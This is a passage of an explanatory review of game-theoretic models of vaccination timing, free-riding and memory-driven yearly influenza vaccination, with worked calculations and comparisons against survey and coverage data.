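Bhattacharyya and Bauch found the equilibrium by computer search. The program starts with some division of the population among the strategies, simulates a whole outbreak and compares the payoffs. It then moves some people to strategies that did better and simulates the outbreak again. Occasionally it randomly changes the share of people using each strategy to keep the search from getting stuck, a method called simulated annealing. At the end, it switches small groups to other strategies to check whether any group gains.

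### The reported results

Bhattacharyya and Bauch report that people mainly delay vaccination, by up to six weeks, for most of the vaccine and disease risks they tried. When influenza is serious (r_inf = 0.03), the most popular choice is to vaccinate in advance, and a few more people follow in the first five weeks. When it is mild (r_inf = 0.0006), the most popular choice is to vaccinate in week 2, and the epidemic is larger and peaks later. Between 17% and 33% of people never vaccinate in these runs, and more people refuse when the vaccine is more effective.

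When people decide for themselves, the combined burden of influenza and side effects is higher than at the social optimum over a wide range of vaccine risks. If the vaccine's risk stays constant, nobody waits at the social optimum. Some people get vaccinated in advance and the rest never do, because anyone who waited would be exposed to the virus and then get vaccinated anyway.

In the game, the epidemic peaks at about week 3 or 4 for every R0 from 1.2 to 3.6. Without vaccination, a higher R0 brings an earlier peak, but in the game a more infectious virus also leads more people to vaccinate early, which slows its spread.

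### The price of waiting one week

The payoffs give an exact price for delay. Compare a person vaccinated in week 3 with one vaccinated in week 4. Neither has any protection through week 4, and from week 6 onwards both are equally well protected. They differ only in week 5, when the first person's vaccine has started to work and the second person's has not. Waiting a week therefore costs

ε × r_inf × (the chance of infection in the added week).

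Putting off an advance vaccination until week 1 costs more, because it adds two unprotected weeks.

Under these payoffs, waiting another week is worthwhile only if the perceived risk of the vaccine falls by more than the expected loss from going unvaccinated that week. With an efficacy of 0.75, a loss of 0.02 from infection and a 1% chance of infection during the week, that expected loss is 0.75 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00015.

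The risk of waiting a week is small compared with people's fears of the vaccine. In one set of simulations where the perceived risk of vaccination declines, it starts between 0.004 and 0.007, while the actual risk is 0.0005. If people expect their fear to fall by even 4% in the coming week, they do better to wait. At the height of an outbreak, when the chance of infection in a week is 5%, the risk of waiting rises to 0.00075, but waiting is still better for anyone whose perceived risk of vaccination is about to fall from 0.004 to 0.003.

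### Would anyone wait if the vaccine's risk were constant?

Under Bhattacharyya and Bauch's own payoffs, people have no reason to delay vaccination if perceived vaccine risk stays the same throughout the outbreak, yet they stress that people delay even then. If the risk never falls, someone who is going to vaccinate anyway gains nothing by waiting and may be exposed to the virus in the meantime. A person who plans to vaccinate in week 2 would do at least as well in week 1, and better still before the outbreak. The argument that rules out waiting at the social optimum therefore also applies to a self-interested person.

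One explanation for the delay is that if everyone got vaccinated in advance there would be no outbreak, so each person would do better to skip the vaccine, or at least to wait. This is right about skipping, which is ordinary free-riding, but not about waiting. A free-rider gains by avoiding the drawbacks of vaccination altogether, and someone who gets vaccinated in week 4 still bears them.

The reported numbers do not fit the payoffs either. In the mild case, vaccination lowers a person's payoff by 0.0005 and infection lowers it by 0.0006. A vaccine that works in 60% of people is worth at most 0.6 × 0.0006 = 0.00036, even to someone certain to catch influenza without it. If it works in 90%, it is worth at most 0.0004, because with R0 = 1.8 an unvaccinated person's risk of infection never exceeds about 74%. Both values are below 0.0005, so nobody should take either vaccine, yet in the reported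 equilibria most people do. Taking the apparent slip literally doesn't remove the mismatch, because everyone would then vaccinate in advance.

The search is the most likely source of the delays. In the mild runs, weekly infections stay below about 1.5% of the population, so a week's delay changes a payoff of nearly 1 by about 0.00001. A program that shifts people between neighbouring weeks and disturbs the shares at random could easily leave many of them in week 2 by accident. Bhattacharyya and Bauch also write that, when people at equilibrium use a mixture of strategies, the search ended with the same payoff for every strategy. That cannot be exactly true while people are still catching influenza, because each week of delay then lowers the payoff.

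The delays could also come from an assumption that the manuscript leaves out. People might be impatient, and if a sore arm next week bothers them about 2% less than a sore arm today, that would outweigh the harm from delay in the mild runs. They might also doubt that the outbreak will come. Waiting could then spare them the vaccine altogether, as it does for the delayers in the smallpox game, but here people commit in advance to a particular week and the outbreak always comes. Neither impatience nor doubt would explain the mild case, since neither gives anyone a reason to take a vaccine whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

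The conclusion that self-interest leads to a higher burden holds even if nobody delays vaccination. At the baseline values, with the slip corrected, people are indifferent between vaccinating in advance and never vaccinating when an unvaccinated person's risk of infection is 0.0005/(0.75 × 0.001), or two-thirds. The final-size relation then gives about 12% coverage, and about 60% of the population catches influenza. At the social optimum, 60% of people vaccinate in advance, there is no epidemic, and the average loss per person is less than half what it is under self-interest.

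The result about R0 also survives in part. If w is the risk at which people are indifferent, the number of people each early case infects at this equilibrium is

R0(1 − εp) = −ln(1 − w)/w.

R0 does not appear on the right-hand side, so at the baseline values the result is 1.65 for any R0 high enough that someone vaccinates. When the virus is more infectious, just enough additional people vaccinate that the epidemic starts out growing at the same speed. This helps explain why the peak might move so little, but not why it should come in week 3 or 4.

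### Vaccinating until a critical time

Other games about timing produce the opposite pattern when the cost of vaccination is constant. Liu and Dayanıklı (2026), in *Modeling Epidemic Spread with Strategic Vaccination and Socialization*, let people choose at every moment how much to mix with others and how fast to seek vaccination, up to a maximum rate. Their model is a mean field game, which has so many players that each responds only to the crowd's overall behaviour. They proved that at equilibrium people seek vaccination at the maximum rate until a critical time and then stop for good, or never begin if the vaccine is too costly from the start.

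The reason is that protection is worth most when most of the epidemic is still to come. A susceptible person weighs the cost of becoming immune against everything they can expect to lose from that moment on. In the main simulation, the cost of becoming immune is 0.2, while an average infection costs about 7. Ignoring the smaller costs of avoiding other people, it is worth continuing as long as the remaining chance of infection is above about 3%. That chance shrinks as the epidemic passes, and once it falls below the critical value it does not rise above it again. (The model also stops counting costs after 80 days, which gives people a further reason to lose interest towards the end.)

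Vaccination in this model still takes weeks, but only because at most about 0.5% of susceptible people can become immune each day. A chart of weekly doses could therefore look much like one from a population that was hesitating, even though everyone wanted the vaccine immediately.

Liu and Dayanıklı also model people who worry about how common the disease is in the whole population, on top of their own risk. In the simulations, these people seek vaccination for longer, but they also mix more, and slightly more of them end up infected. Stricter isolation of infected people has a stronger effect, suppressing the outbreak so well that nobody seeks vaccination.

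Another set of runs uses survey data from Illinois to give three income groups different costs. Vaccination costs the low-income group about two-thirds more than the high-income group, for reasons such as travel, time off work and poorer access to insurance. People on low incomes stop seeking the vaccine sooner and try to make up for it by seeing fewer people, but they still have the most infections. When vaccination becomes equally cheap for everyone, all three groups keep seeking it for longer, and the low-income group's behavior changes most. People in these runs stop early because of opportunity cost, but someone looking only at uptake might mistake the reason for fear.

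People in these games free-ride by stopping vaccination too soon. *Recent Advances in Modeling and Control of Epidemics* (2022), a review of mean field models, describes a game by Doncel, Gast and Gaujal in which the optimal policy for the whole population has the same structure as the equilibrium. Liu and Dayanıklı add that self-interested people in that game vaccinate for a shorter period than a planner would want.

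The point at which people stop getting vaccinated can therefore be a clue to what they think of the vaccine. If they stop while the risk of infection is still high, they must see large drawbacks to vaccination. Laguzet and Turinici (2024) applied a game of this kind to the French H1N1 campaign of 2009–10. Their results hint that a group of people stopped at levels of infection risk that indicated a pessimistic view of the vaccine's risk. Long queues or a belief that influenza posed little danger could produce the same pattern, so this is only weak evidence that people feared the vaccine.

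### Learning from the people who go first

Waiting is easier to justify in Bhattacharyya and Bauch's other case, where the perceived risk of the vaccine starts high and falls to the actual risk as the total number of vaccinated people grows. The drawback of waiting is the same as before, but the fall in perceived risk can now outweigh it.

Suppose the vaccine seems to carry a risk of 0.005 today and will seem to carry one of 0.0005 after enough people have taken it. The fall of 0.0045 is thirty times the expected harm from waiting a week at a 1% chance of infection, so everyone would prefer to wait. But if everyone waits, no evidence accumulates and the perceived risk stays at 0.005. If people are all alike, some will go first only if waiting for the evidence means accepting a 30% chance of infection.

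Real people differ, which makes the problem easier. A nurse or someone with severe asthma has more to lose by waiting, so they may go first. Others may know enough about similar vaccines that they would learn little from watching.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review of how people learn from one another's choices, describes the same problem for purchases and investments that cannot be undone. Those who act early give everyone else information but get nothing in return for it, so at equilibrium people can wait too long. You could call this free-riding on evidence rather than on immunity.

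Free-riding on evidence is harder to correct than free-riding on herd immunity. When few people vaccinate, the risk of infection rises, which pushes people back towards the vaccine. But low uptake also means that little evidence about the vaccine accumulates, so people stay afraid of it. Both kinds of free-riding can appear in one outbreak. In one of Bhattacharyya and Bauch's simulation runs, vaccination peaks twice. They attribute the first peak to a rapid fall in the perceived risk of the vaccine and the second to people who had put off vaccination because they were relying on herd immunity.

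More surprisingly, raising the number of vaccinations needed to bring the vaccine's perceived risk down to its actual risk leads more people to vaccinate early and fewer to catch influenza. The condition for waiting suggests that this happens because people wait when they expect the vaccine to seem much safer soon, and they have little reason to wait if its perceived risk falls slowly.

### Why early reassurance has the larger effect

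If fear of the vaccine is high at the start, few people take it in the first weeks. There is then little evidence of its safety, so perceived risk falls slowly and fewer people vaccinate in the following weeks, which again limits the evidence. Bhattacharyya and Bauch found that greater initial fear led to lower coverage, more people who never vaccinated and a higher perceived risk throughout the outbreak.

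They conclude that reassurance at the start would achieve much more than the same effort spread over the outbreak. Suppose a health agency can persuade 1,000 hesitant people. If it persuades them before the first week, they add to the evidence that everyone else sees in every later week. If it persuades them in week 5, they can influence only those who are still undecided. They are also unprotected until week 7, after a peak in week 3 or 4, and some will already have had influenza.

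Free-riding limits the effect, because early vaccinations also lower the risk of infection. Still, when Bhattacharyya and Bauch set the perceived risk of the vaccine to its actual value from the beginning, most of those who vaccinated did so in advance, and far fewer people caught influenza. This is expected from the payoffs, since no one gains by waiting if the perceived risk will not fall further.

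If a health ministry announces that safety results will appear next month, cautious people have a reason to delay vaccination until then. Publishing the results immediately would remove that reason. Bhattacharyya and Bauch simulated different starting levels of fear, not an information campaign, so their conclusion assumes that a campaign can change people's minds.

Some delay can be good for the population when the vaccine is new. If planners are as unsure about its safety as everyone else, vaccination also starts more slowly in this model's social optimum. People still vaccinate earlier than in the equilibrium, coverage is higher, and the outbreak is much smaller.

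### What uncertainty adds to the value of waiting

In Bhattacharyya and Bauch's model, news about the vaccine is always good, and people can foresee how much their fear will fall. This is odd, because someone who knew they would think the vaccine safe next month would have good reason to think it safe now. Real news may be good or bad, and this uncertainty makes waiting sensible for someone who weighs the evidence well.

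For example, a person might have a 30% chance of catching influenza over the rest of the outbreak. If infection means a loss of 0.02 and the vaccine's efficacy is 0.75, its protection is worth 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.0045 to them, or 45 points of 0.0001 each. They think there is an 80% chance that vaccinating means a loss of 10 points and a 20% chance that it means a loss of 110, which averages 30 points. Vaccinating now would therefore gain them 45 − 30 = 15 points on average.

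Now suppose that they could learn the truth by waiting a week, which would reduce their gain from vaccination by the 1.5 points worked out earlier. If the vaccine is safe, they take it and gain 45 − 10 − 1.5 = 33.5 points. If it is dangerous, they refuse it and gain nothing. The average gain is 80% of 33.5, or 26.8 points, so waiting is better by almost 12 points. This is true even though, on average, they expect the vaccine to look exactly as risky next week as it does today.

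Information is valuable here because it might change the decision. If the bad possibility were a loss of 40 points instead of 110, the person would take the vaccine whatever they learned, and would lose 1.5 points by waiting, without any benefit. A higher risk of infection also weakens the case for waiting. With the original numbers, the person should vaccinate at once if the chance of infection in the coming week is above about 11%.

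The example favors waiting because it assumes that one week is enough to learn whether the vaccine is safe. If 10,000 people take a vaccine without serious harm, that is strong evidence against a risk of 1 in 1,000 but only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 100,000. People who worry about very rare side effects may have to wait a long time for enough evidence, and they risk infection each week until then.

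Singh and Kavitha (2023) studied an extreme case, in which a government offers celebrities payments to take a new vaccine within a fixed number of days, hoping that the public will follow. The game is stochastic because each day brings new, random data on side effects from people vaccinated elsewhere in the world. The celebrities use these data to update a running average. Of the game's many equilibria, the best for the celebrities is "wait-and-watch", in which none of them vaccinates until the last day on which they can decide.

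They assume that no celebrity can catch the disease during this short period, so waiting does them no harm and any useful information is worth waiting for. Evidence also keeps arriving while everyone waits, because it comes from abroad. Neither condition would hold for a whole population during an outbreak. The payment also stays the same from day to day. If it shrank daily, celebrities would lose money by waiting.

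Free-riding begins on the last day if the government needs only some of the celebrities to vaccinate. Each would prefer to leave it to the others, and at equilibrium they may vaccinate only with some probability. If the government needs all of them, none can rely on the rest. Singh and Kavitha found that a government that wants to be nearly certain of eradicating the disease pays least when it needs every celebrity to vaccinate.

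The risk of waiting also depends on how soon the next chance to vaccinate will come. *Evolutionary Vaccination Games with premature vaccines to combat ongoing deadly pandemic* (Singh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) models people who get chances to vaccinate at random times and who fear side effects less as more people take the vaccine. Turning down a dose when vaccine is scarce may mean a long and dangerous wait, but people procrastinate when it is plentiful because another chance will come soon. In the model, a larger supply leads to a larger infected share of the population at equilibrium.

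Suppose unprotected people catch the disease at a rate of 1% per week. If opportunities to vaccinate come once a week on average, someone who declines has about a 1% chance of catching the disease before the next one. If they come every ten weeks on average, the chance is about 9%. This makes the result plausible, but the result comes from a model in which recovered people can catch the disease again and the population keeps growing. The model describes a long-run balance and doesn't show that a shortage would have helped during the single wave of a pandemic.

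### How much the same vaccinations achieve if they come late

Lu and Ouyang (2019), in *Dynamic Vaccination Game in A Heterogeneous Mixing Population*, measured the harm done by delay while keeping the number of vaccinations the same. Their population is a random network with an average of seven contacts per person. The vaccine is perfect, but people dread it and weigh this dread against the risk of infection.

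At equilibrium, 78.7% of people eventually get vaccinated, yet 17.7% catch the disease. Lu and Ouyang calculate that only about 0.2% would have caught it if the same share of the population, chosen at random, had been vaccinated before the outbreak. (Their formula seems to give about 0.4% with these values, which is still tiny.) An early case in this network would infect about 3.5 others if nobody were immune, so the herd immunity threshold is about 71%. Enough people got vaccinated to prevent the epidemic, but many did so too late.

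This model cannot explain why people wait, because Lu and Ouyang assume the delay. They make the rate of vaccination proportional to the current rate of dangerous contacts, so hardly anyone seeks the vaccine while the disease is rare. Their result shows how harmful such waiting would be.

Waiting is especially risky for people with many contacts. They seek the vaccine soonest once the outbreak begins, but they tend to be infected even sooner. As the number of contacts increases, the chance of being vaccinated in time first rises and then falls, so many of the people most able to spread the disease catch it before they can be vaccinated.

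## Seasonal influenza: deciding each year from memory

Parents decide about a measles vaccine once per child, but people decide about the influenza vaccine every autumn, because the virus changes and immunity fades. By then they know how last winter went. *Can Influenza Epidemics Be Prevented by Voluntary Vaccination?* (Vardavas, Breban and Blower, 2007) models this yearly decision as a game. Players become more or less likely to vaccinate depending on whether vaccination proved necessary in past seasons, and they do not calculate the risk of the coming one.

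The vaccine in this game carries no risk and protects perfectly. With such a vaccine, the one-off games described earlier lead to coverage at the herd immunity threshold. In this game, coverage stays below the threshold in nearly every season, and when it does reach the threshold, a severe epidemic follows a year later.

### The El Farol bar problem

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, based a puzzle on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. A hundred people would each like to go, but only if fewer than 60 turn up, and nobody knows what the others will do. If everyone expects a quiet evening, everyone goes and the bar is packed. Any forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong because they all act on it, so people cannot work out what to expect by logic alone.

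Arthur's bar-goers therefore reason inductively, by trying out forecasts and trusting the ones that have worked lately. In his illustration, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Bar Problem* (2022), if 70% of the forecasts are above 60 for a while, only about 30 people show up. That discredits the high forecasts and favours those near 30. Individuals' beliefs never settle, but together they produce a steady pattern.

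Breban, Vardavas and Blower, in *Inductive Reasoning Games as Influenza Vaccination Models*, compare getting vaccinated to going to the bar. Coverage above the threshold corresponds to a crowded bar, since in both cases the trip was not worth making. The analogy is imperfect because someone who stays away from a half-empty bar has always missed a good evening, while an unvaccinated person may get through an epidemic without being infected and conclude that they chose well.

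### How memory changes the chance of vaccinating

Each person has some probability of vaccinating in a given season. When the season ends, they judge whether vaccination was necessary for them, or would have been. This gives four cases, and the last column shows what happens in each to someone whose probability was 50%.

| What happened this season | Conclusion | Probability next season |
|---|---|---|
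| Vaccinated, and there was an epidemic | Necessary | 65% |
| Vaccinated, and there was no epidemic | Unnecessary | 35% |
| Unvaccinated and infected | Necessary | 65% |
| Unvaccinated and not infected | Unnecessary | 35% |

These figures come from a running average. After many seasons, each person's new probability is s times the old one, plus 1 − s if vaccination was necessary. The memory parameter s lies between 0 and 1, and the main runs use s = 0.7. Each season then counts for 70% as much as the season after it, and a memory loses half its weight in 1.9 years.

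Vardavas and colleagues add a parameter, adaptability, that sets how much people act on what they remember. In the main runs, people act fully on their memories. When adaptability is lower, they partly keep last year's probability of vaccinating, regardless of what happened.

Vaccinated people all count the vaccine as fully necessary if the epidemic infected even 1% of the unvaccinated, and as a waste of effort if it infected nobody. Most of the model's striking behaviour comes from this jump.

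### What follows a season without an epidemic

Breban and colleagues averaged these rules over a large population. Let pc be the herd immunity threshold and q(p) an unvaccinated person's risk of infection at coverage p, which they take to fall in a straight line:

q(p) = q(0)(1 − p/pc) below the threshold, and zero at or above it.

Next season's coverage is then

p + (1 − s)(1 − p)q(p) if p is below pc,

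s × p if p is at or above pc.

In the first formula, (1 − p)q(p) is the epidemic size, so coverage rises by 1 − s, or 0.3, for every infection. After an epidemic, vaccinated people also become more likely to vaccinate again, and unvaccinated people who escaped infection become less likely to vaccinate, but on average these changes cancel out.

The published values are s = 0.7, pc = 0.6 and q(0) = 0.8. Suppose coverage reaches 60% and there is no epidemic. The formulas then give:

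| Seasons later | Coverage | Risk if unvaccinated | Epidemic size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 42% | 24% | 14% |
| 2 | 46% | 18% | 10% |
| 3 | 49% | 14% | 7% |
| 4 | 51% | 12% | 6% |
| 5 | 53% | 9% | 4% |
| 10 | 57% | 3% | 1% |

Coverage falls because some of the people who had been vaccinating reliably skip a year. While coverage rises slowly towards the threshold, people who vaccinate see an epidemic every year and conclude that they were right to, while most of those who don't vaccinate escape infection and conclude that they were right not to. By the time coverage reaches 60%, nearly everyone is either almost certain to vaccinate or almost certain not to. One season without an epidemic then lowers the first group's probability of vaccinating from nearly 100% to about 70%, so about three in ten of them skip the next vaccination.

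Epidemics in the model vary from negligible to severe even though the virus does not change and R0 is 2.5 in every season. Vardavas and colleagues suggest that people's vaccination decisions may be an overlooked cause of the differences between real influenza seasons.

Coverage has to rise 18 points to return to 60%, and each infection per 100 people raises it by 0.3 points, so the recovery takes 60 infections per 100 people. More than two-thirds of them occur in the first five seasons. The total is the same for any value of s, because a longer memory reduces the initial fall and the effect of each infection in the same proportion. But a longer memory makes the worst season milder. With s = 0.9, coverage falls only to 54% and the next epidemic infects about 4% of the population. With s = 0.5, coverage falls to 30% and the epidemic infects 28%.

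A few extra vaccinations can therefore do harm later. At 59% coverage, about 0.5% of the population catches influenza and coverage continues to rise slowly. If slightly more people vaccinate and coverage passes 60%, those infections disappear, but 14% of the population is infected a year later. *The Vaccinee's Dilemma*, an early account of the same game, calls this result perverse and notes that the severity of the next epidemic depends on how far coverage exceeded the threshold. By the formula above, that epidemic is worst when coverage only just exceeded the threshold. Coverage of 75% would fall to about 53%, and the epidemic would infect only about 5% of the population.

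Here, "worse" means a worse later season. Even the worst season in the cycle infects far fewer people than the 80% who would be infected in a season with no vaccination.

### Why prevention is so rare

In simulations with 100,000 people, Vardavas and colleagues found that coverage exceeded the threshold, and so prevented an epidemic, about once every 35 years. According to the averaged formulas, coverage should never return to the threshold. As it nears the 60% threshold, epidemics get smaller, fewer people have a reason to change their minds, and the gap narrows by about 16% a year but never closes.

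Chance closes it in the simulations. Each person's decision is partly random, so the number who vaccinate varies a little from year to year, and eventually a lucky year pushes coverage over the line. Breban and colleagues estimate the time this takes as

log(N × pc) / (−2 log λ),

where N is the number of people deciding and λ is the share of the gap that remains after a year, here 0.84. For 100,000 people this gives about 32 years, close to the simulations. For a country of 300 million it gives about 55, because random differences between individuals average out in a larger population.

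In reality, events such as a vaccine shortage or an alarming news story affect many people at once, so their effects on coverage do not average out. If such events moved coverage by one percentage point in a typical year, coverage could cross the threshold by chance after about 15 years, however large the country.

Using a straight line for q(p) matters even more. At 42% coverage and R0 = 2.5, the line gives an unvaccinated person a 24% risk of infection, compared with 55% from the SIR model's final-size relation, although Vardavas and colleagues call the line a good approximation to that model. With the final-size relation, the epidemic after an epidemic-free season would infect 32% of the population instead of 14%, and coverage would recover much faster, to 52% and then 56%.

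The difference is larger still near the threshold, where the final-size relation puts the size of a small epidemic at about twice the gap between coverage and the threshold, while the straight line puts it at about half the gap. If outbreaks run their full course, λ is 0.4 instead of 0.84, and the same formula gives a cycle of about 6 years instead of 32. Breban and colleagues say that the qualitative results do not depend on the exact shape of q(p), and the cycle does still occur with this change. But the figure of "once in 35 years" comes from the straight line, so it would be a mistake to use it as a forecast.

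### Paying once for several years

Vardavas and colleagues tried two incentives. Under the first, anyone who pays for one vaccination gets the next few years' vaccinations free. People in the programme vaccinate every year, but they still judge whether each vaccination was necessary. When the programme ends, they use those judgements to decide whether to pay again.

With three free years, epidemics were more frequent but much less severe than without the programme. With fifteen, severe epidemics became more frequent, occurring about every fifteen years. The difference depends on how long people remember. Suppose someone joins after a bad epidemic, when they are nearly certain to vaccinate, and no epidemic occurs while they are enrolled. Their probability of paying again is 0.7⁴, or 24%, after one paid and three free seasons, but 0.7¹⁶, or 0.3%, after one paid and fifteen free seasons.

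A severe epidemic also makes many people join in the same year, so their free years run out together. In the fifteen-year programme, a large part of the population then decides at the same time whether to get vaccinated, with almost no memory of influenza. People leave and rejoin the three-year programme all the time. Some rejoin soon after catching influenza, which keeps both the drops in membership and the epidemics small.

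Breban and colleagues found that, with the published values, three is also the smallest number of free years that makes a real difference to average coverage. With fewer, coverage still rises slowly towards the threshold and can overshoot it by chance. Coverage settles into a regular six-year cycle when there are three free years, and small random variations do not disturb it. The programmes worked best when people had long memories and readily acted on them.

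The word "free" is misleading here, because nothing in the equations depends on price. Coverage changes because the model assumes that everyone who joins gets vaccinated every year, even after a season that led them to think the vaccine was pointless. The result is therefore better evidence for a binding commitment than for a discount. In practice, someone who has to take an afternoon off work for each dose might well stop going, whether or not the dose is prepaid.

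### Free vaccination for the family

In the second programme, the head of a family pays for their own vaccination and the rest of the family is vaccinated free. The head then judges the season by how many family members caught influenza. Vardavas and colleagues were surprised to find that the programme made severe epidemics more frequent.

If 100,000 people live in families of eight, only 12,500 people decide, and each decision moves coverage by eight people. Random variation in coverage is then almost three times as large as if everyone decided individually, so coverage crosses the threshold and the collapse comes sooner. According to the formula for cycle length, the cycle is about 19% shorter, roughly 28 years instead of 35. Since each cycle involves about 60 infections per 100 people, a shorter cycle means more infections per year.

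This is a weak reason to oppose free family vaccination. The effect depends on coverage varying mainly because individuals decide independently, which is unlikely in a real country. The model also leaves out the possibility that more families would accept a vaccine that costs them less, which is the main reason to offer such a programme. It also treats infections within a family as independent, although people who live together infect each other.

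### A vaccine that lasts for years

A universal influenza vaccine would protect against many strains for several years. *A universal long-term flu vaccine may not prevent severe epidemics* (Vardavas, Breban and Blower, 2010) points out that such a vaccine would resemble the prepaid programme, because one decision would protect a person for years, during which they would see little influenza and gradually stop worrying about it.

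The results are similar too. A vaccine that protects for three or four years leads to small, frequent epidemics, and one that protects for eight to twelve years leads to rare, severe ones. After a severe epidemic, many people get vaccinated in the same year. Their protection then wears off in the same year, when the last epidemic is a distant memory. (Read literally, the paper's appendix counts a season of successful free-riding as a reason to vaccinate. This must be a slip, since the rest of the paper treats it as a reason not to.)

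Commitment is a much more plausible assumption here than in the prepaid programme, because immunity requires no further visits to a clinic. Synchronised timing is more doubtful, since people are born, move, and lose immunity at different times, which would spread the decisions out. A health service could also do this deliberately by inviting a tenth of the population each year. Vardavas and colleagues instead recommend that a long-lasting vaccine come with yearly reminders of the risk of an epidemic.

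Two universal vaccines had entered early human trials by the end of 2008. CDC's *Flu Vaccination Coverage, United States, 2024–25 Influenza Season* still recommends yearly vaccination for everyone aged six months or older who can safely have it. No country therefore has experience with a long-lasting vaccine to compare with the prediction.

### What people learn from the news

In the basic game, vaccinated people learn only whether there was an epidemic, so they judge their last vaccination either necessary or unnecessary. Breban (2011), in *Health Newscasts for Increasing Influenza Vaccination Coverage*, asked what would happen if news reports told them more, so that they could score that vaccination anywhere between 0 and 1.

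Breban proved that no such news can prevent epidemics permanently. Once coverage is above the threshold needed to prevent an epidemic, unvaccinated people don't get infected, so they have no reason to regret skipping vaccination. If vaccinated people are even slightly dissatisfied with a vaccination they did not need, coverage must then fall. However, more detailed news can remove the sudden jump at the threshold, so that coverage settles at a stable level below it.

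That sounds like an improvement, and Breban suggests that newscasts could suppress severe epidemics as prepaid vaccination does, with less organisation. The stable levels are low, though. With the published values of pc and q(0), Breban's four examples work out as follows:

| How vaccinated people score their last vaccination | Stable coverage | Infected every season |
|---|---|---|
| By the risk they avoided, plus credit for helping unvaccinated people stay healthy | 42% | 14% |
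| By the share of people who were unvaccinated | 40% | 16% |
| By the risk to an unvaccinated person | 34% | 23% |
| By the share of the whole population infected | 33% | 25% |

Even in the best of these, every season is about as bad as the worst season of the basic cycle. Breban counts severe epidemics as suppressed only if stable coverage is above the lowest coverage in that cycle, which is 42% when s = 0.7. Only the first of the four examples meets this criterion, and barely. With a shorter memory of s = 0.5, the lowest coverage is 30% and all four meet it, but they still produce several times as many infections per year as the basic cycle does on average.

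Coverage stays high in the basic game because vaccinated players overreact to small epidemics. At 55% coverage, an unvaccinated person's risk is about 7%, yet vaccinated people count the vaccine as fully necessary. When they learn from accurate news that they avoided a 7% risk, many of them stop vaccinating. In both the first and last examples, people know the infection rate and the coverage, so the same facts can raise or lower coverage depending on how people interpret them. Breban says the data needed to tell which response is more likely do not exist.

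### How much rests on the assumptions

In the earlier games, a risk-free vaccine could eradicate a disease. Vardavas and colleagues attribute their different result to influenza's yearly vaccination decisions and to memory. The difference also arises partly because their players want to avoid infection "preferably without having to be vaccinated". If they didn't mind being vaccinated, they would have no reason to stop after a quiet season. Vaccination still takes time they could spend on other things, but the model doesn't specify how much, and someone who would give up five minutes to avoid influenza follows the same rule as someone who would give up five days.

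The players also never discuss their decisions. If people could hear in October that coverage was heading for 42%, some would reconsider, and the collapse would be smaller. People who copy each other could also make the collapse larger, a possibility that models of imitation examine. Vardavas and colleagues acknowledge that people who kept vaccinating after it stopped seeming worthwhile to them might prevent epidemics.

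Keeping R0 constant is a sensible way to show that behaviour alone can make seasons differ, but it cannot show how much of the real variation behaviour explains. It probably also makes epidemic-free seasons too rare. If a milder strain with R0 = 2 arrived while coverage was 55%, the threshold would be 50%, so there would be no epidemic. Fewer vaccinated people would then vaccinate again, and coverage would fall to about 39% by the time the usual strain returned the next season. The model also makes all unvaccinated people fully susceptible again each autumn. If people infected the previous winter kept some immunity, the season after a severe epidemic would be milder.

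The most important assumption is that people's judgment of a season jumps at the herd immunity threshold. Ordinary people do not know this threshold, and few could tell a season with no epidemic from one that infected 0.5% of the population. If their judgment changed gradually with the size of the epidemic, as in Breban's examples, coverage would stabilize instead of cycling.

### Comparing the model with real decisions and real coverage

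Walsh, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Using a computational cognitive model*, tested whether people decide from memory in this way. Vardavas was one of the authors. They surveyed a panel of American adults from 2016 to 2020, starting with 2,173 people, and asked every year whether they had been vaccinated and whether they thought they had had influenza. In the final season, vaccination rates depended on the previous season as follows:

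| Previous season | Vaccinated in the final season |
|---|---|
| Vaccinated, no influenza | 92.1% |
| Vaccinated, influenza | 88.4% |
| Unvaccinated, influenza | 34.5% |
| Unvaccinated, no influenza | 16.0% |

Among unvaccinated people, those who had been ill were about 18 percentage points more likely to get vaccinated the next time. The game predicts an effect in the same direction and of roughly similar size: with s = 0.7, infection should make a difference of 30 points between two otherwise similar people. The respondents also fall into two groups with strong habits, as the game's players do, although this could reflect lasting differences between people. Older and more educated respondents were more likely to get vaccinated.

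Memories faded faster than in the game. Walsh and colleagues fitted a model of human memory to the answers and found that an experience from two seasons ago had 45% of the strength of one from last season, compared with 70% in the game. Unlike in the game, the experiences of friends, relatives and colleagues also influenced decisions, but a person's own experience had far more influence than that of any single contact.

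The survey could not test the step that causes the collapse, in which three in ten regular vaccinators drop out after a season without an epidemic. No such season occurred, because each season at least some respondents reported influenza. The winter of 2020–21 came closer to being one, since influenza nearly vanished during the Covid-19 pandemic, but people had reason to credit masks and closed schools rather than vaccination.

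Coverage figures test the basic game more directly. In that game, any coverage below the threshold leads to an epidemic, and any epidemic raises coverage the next year. Coverage can therefore never fall from a level below the threshold, which Breban puts at 50% to 70% for influenza. Yet adult coverage in the United States fell from 43.3% to 37.1% in the 2017–18 season, according to the American Hospital Association's *CDC* (2018). *Trends in influenza vaccination coverage rates in Germany over five seasons* reports a fall from 26.8% to 22.2% between the 2001/02 and 2002/03 seasons, followed by a rise to 32.5% over the next three. Both falls began below the threshold, so something other than a season without an epidemic must have caused them.

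What happened next in the United States fits the game better. The 2017–18 season was severe, and PBS's *Flu vaccinations rise sharply in both children and adults* (2018) reported that by the middle of the following November, adult coverage was 6.4 percentage points higher than a year earlier. In the survey by Walsh and colleagues, 9.4% of people said they had had influenza in 2017–18, which in the game would raise coverage by about 3 percentage points. The PBS article warns that the figures do not show whether the bad season caused the increase or people were getting vaccinated earlier. It also notes that the main virus in 2017–18 was H3N2, a type associated with worse seasons, so low coverage may not have made that season severe.

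*Erratic Flu Vaccination Emerges from Short-Sighted Behavior in Contact Networks* (Cornforth, Reluga and colleagues, 2011) models people who judge their risk by past epidemics and by how many contacts they have. When people remember only the last season, coverage can alternate yearly between nearly everyone and hardly anyone. Longer memories remove these swings. Cornforth and colleagues also looked for regular cycles in real coverage, which rose quickly in the 1980s and 1990s and then levelled off, but found no significant correlation between coverage in seasons up to five years apart.

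That is good evidence against large swings every two years, but a test that goes back only five years could not detect a cycle lasting decades. The level of coverage is a bigger problem for Vardavas and colleagues' game, which predicts that coverage spends most of its time just below the threshold, with small epidemics. In the United States, adult coverage has stayed well below the estimated threshold while influenza returned every winter, and most people who had not been vaccinated the year before still did not get vaccinated.

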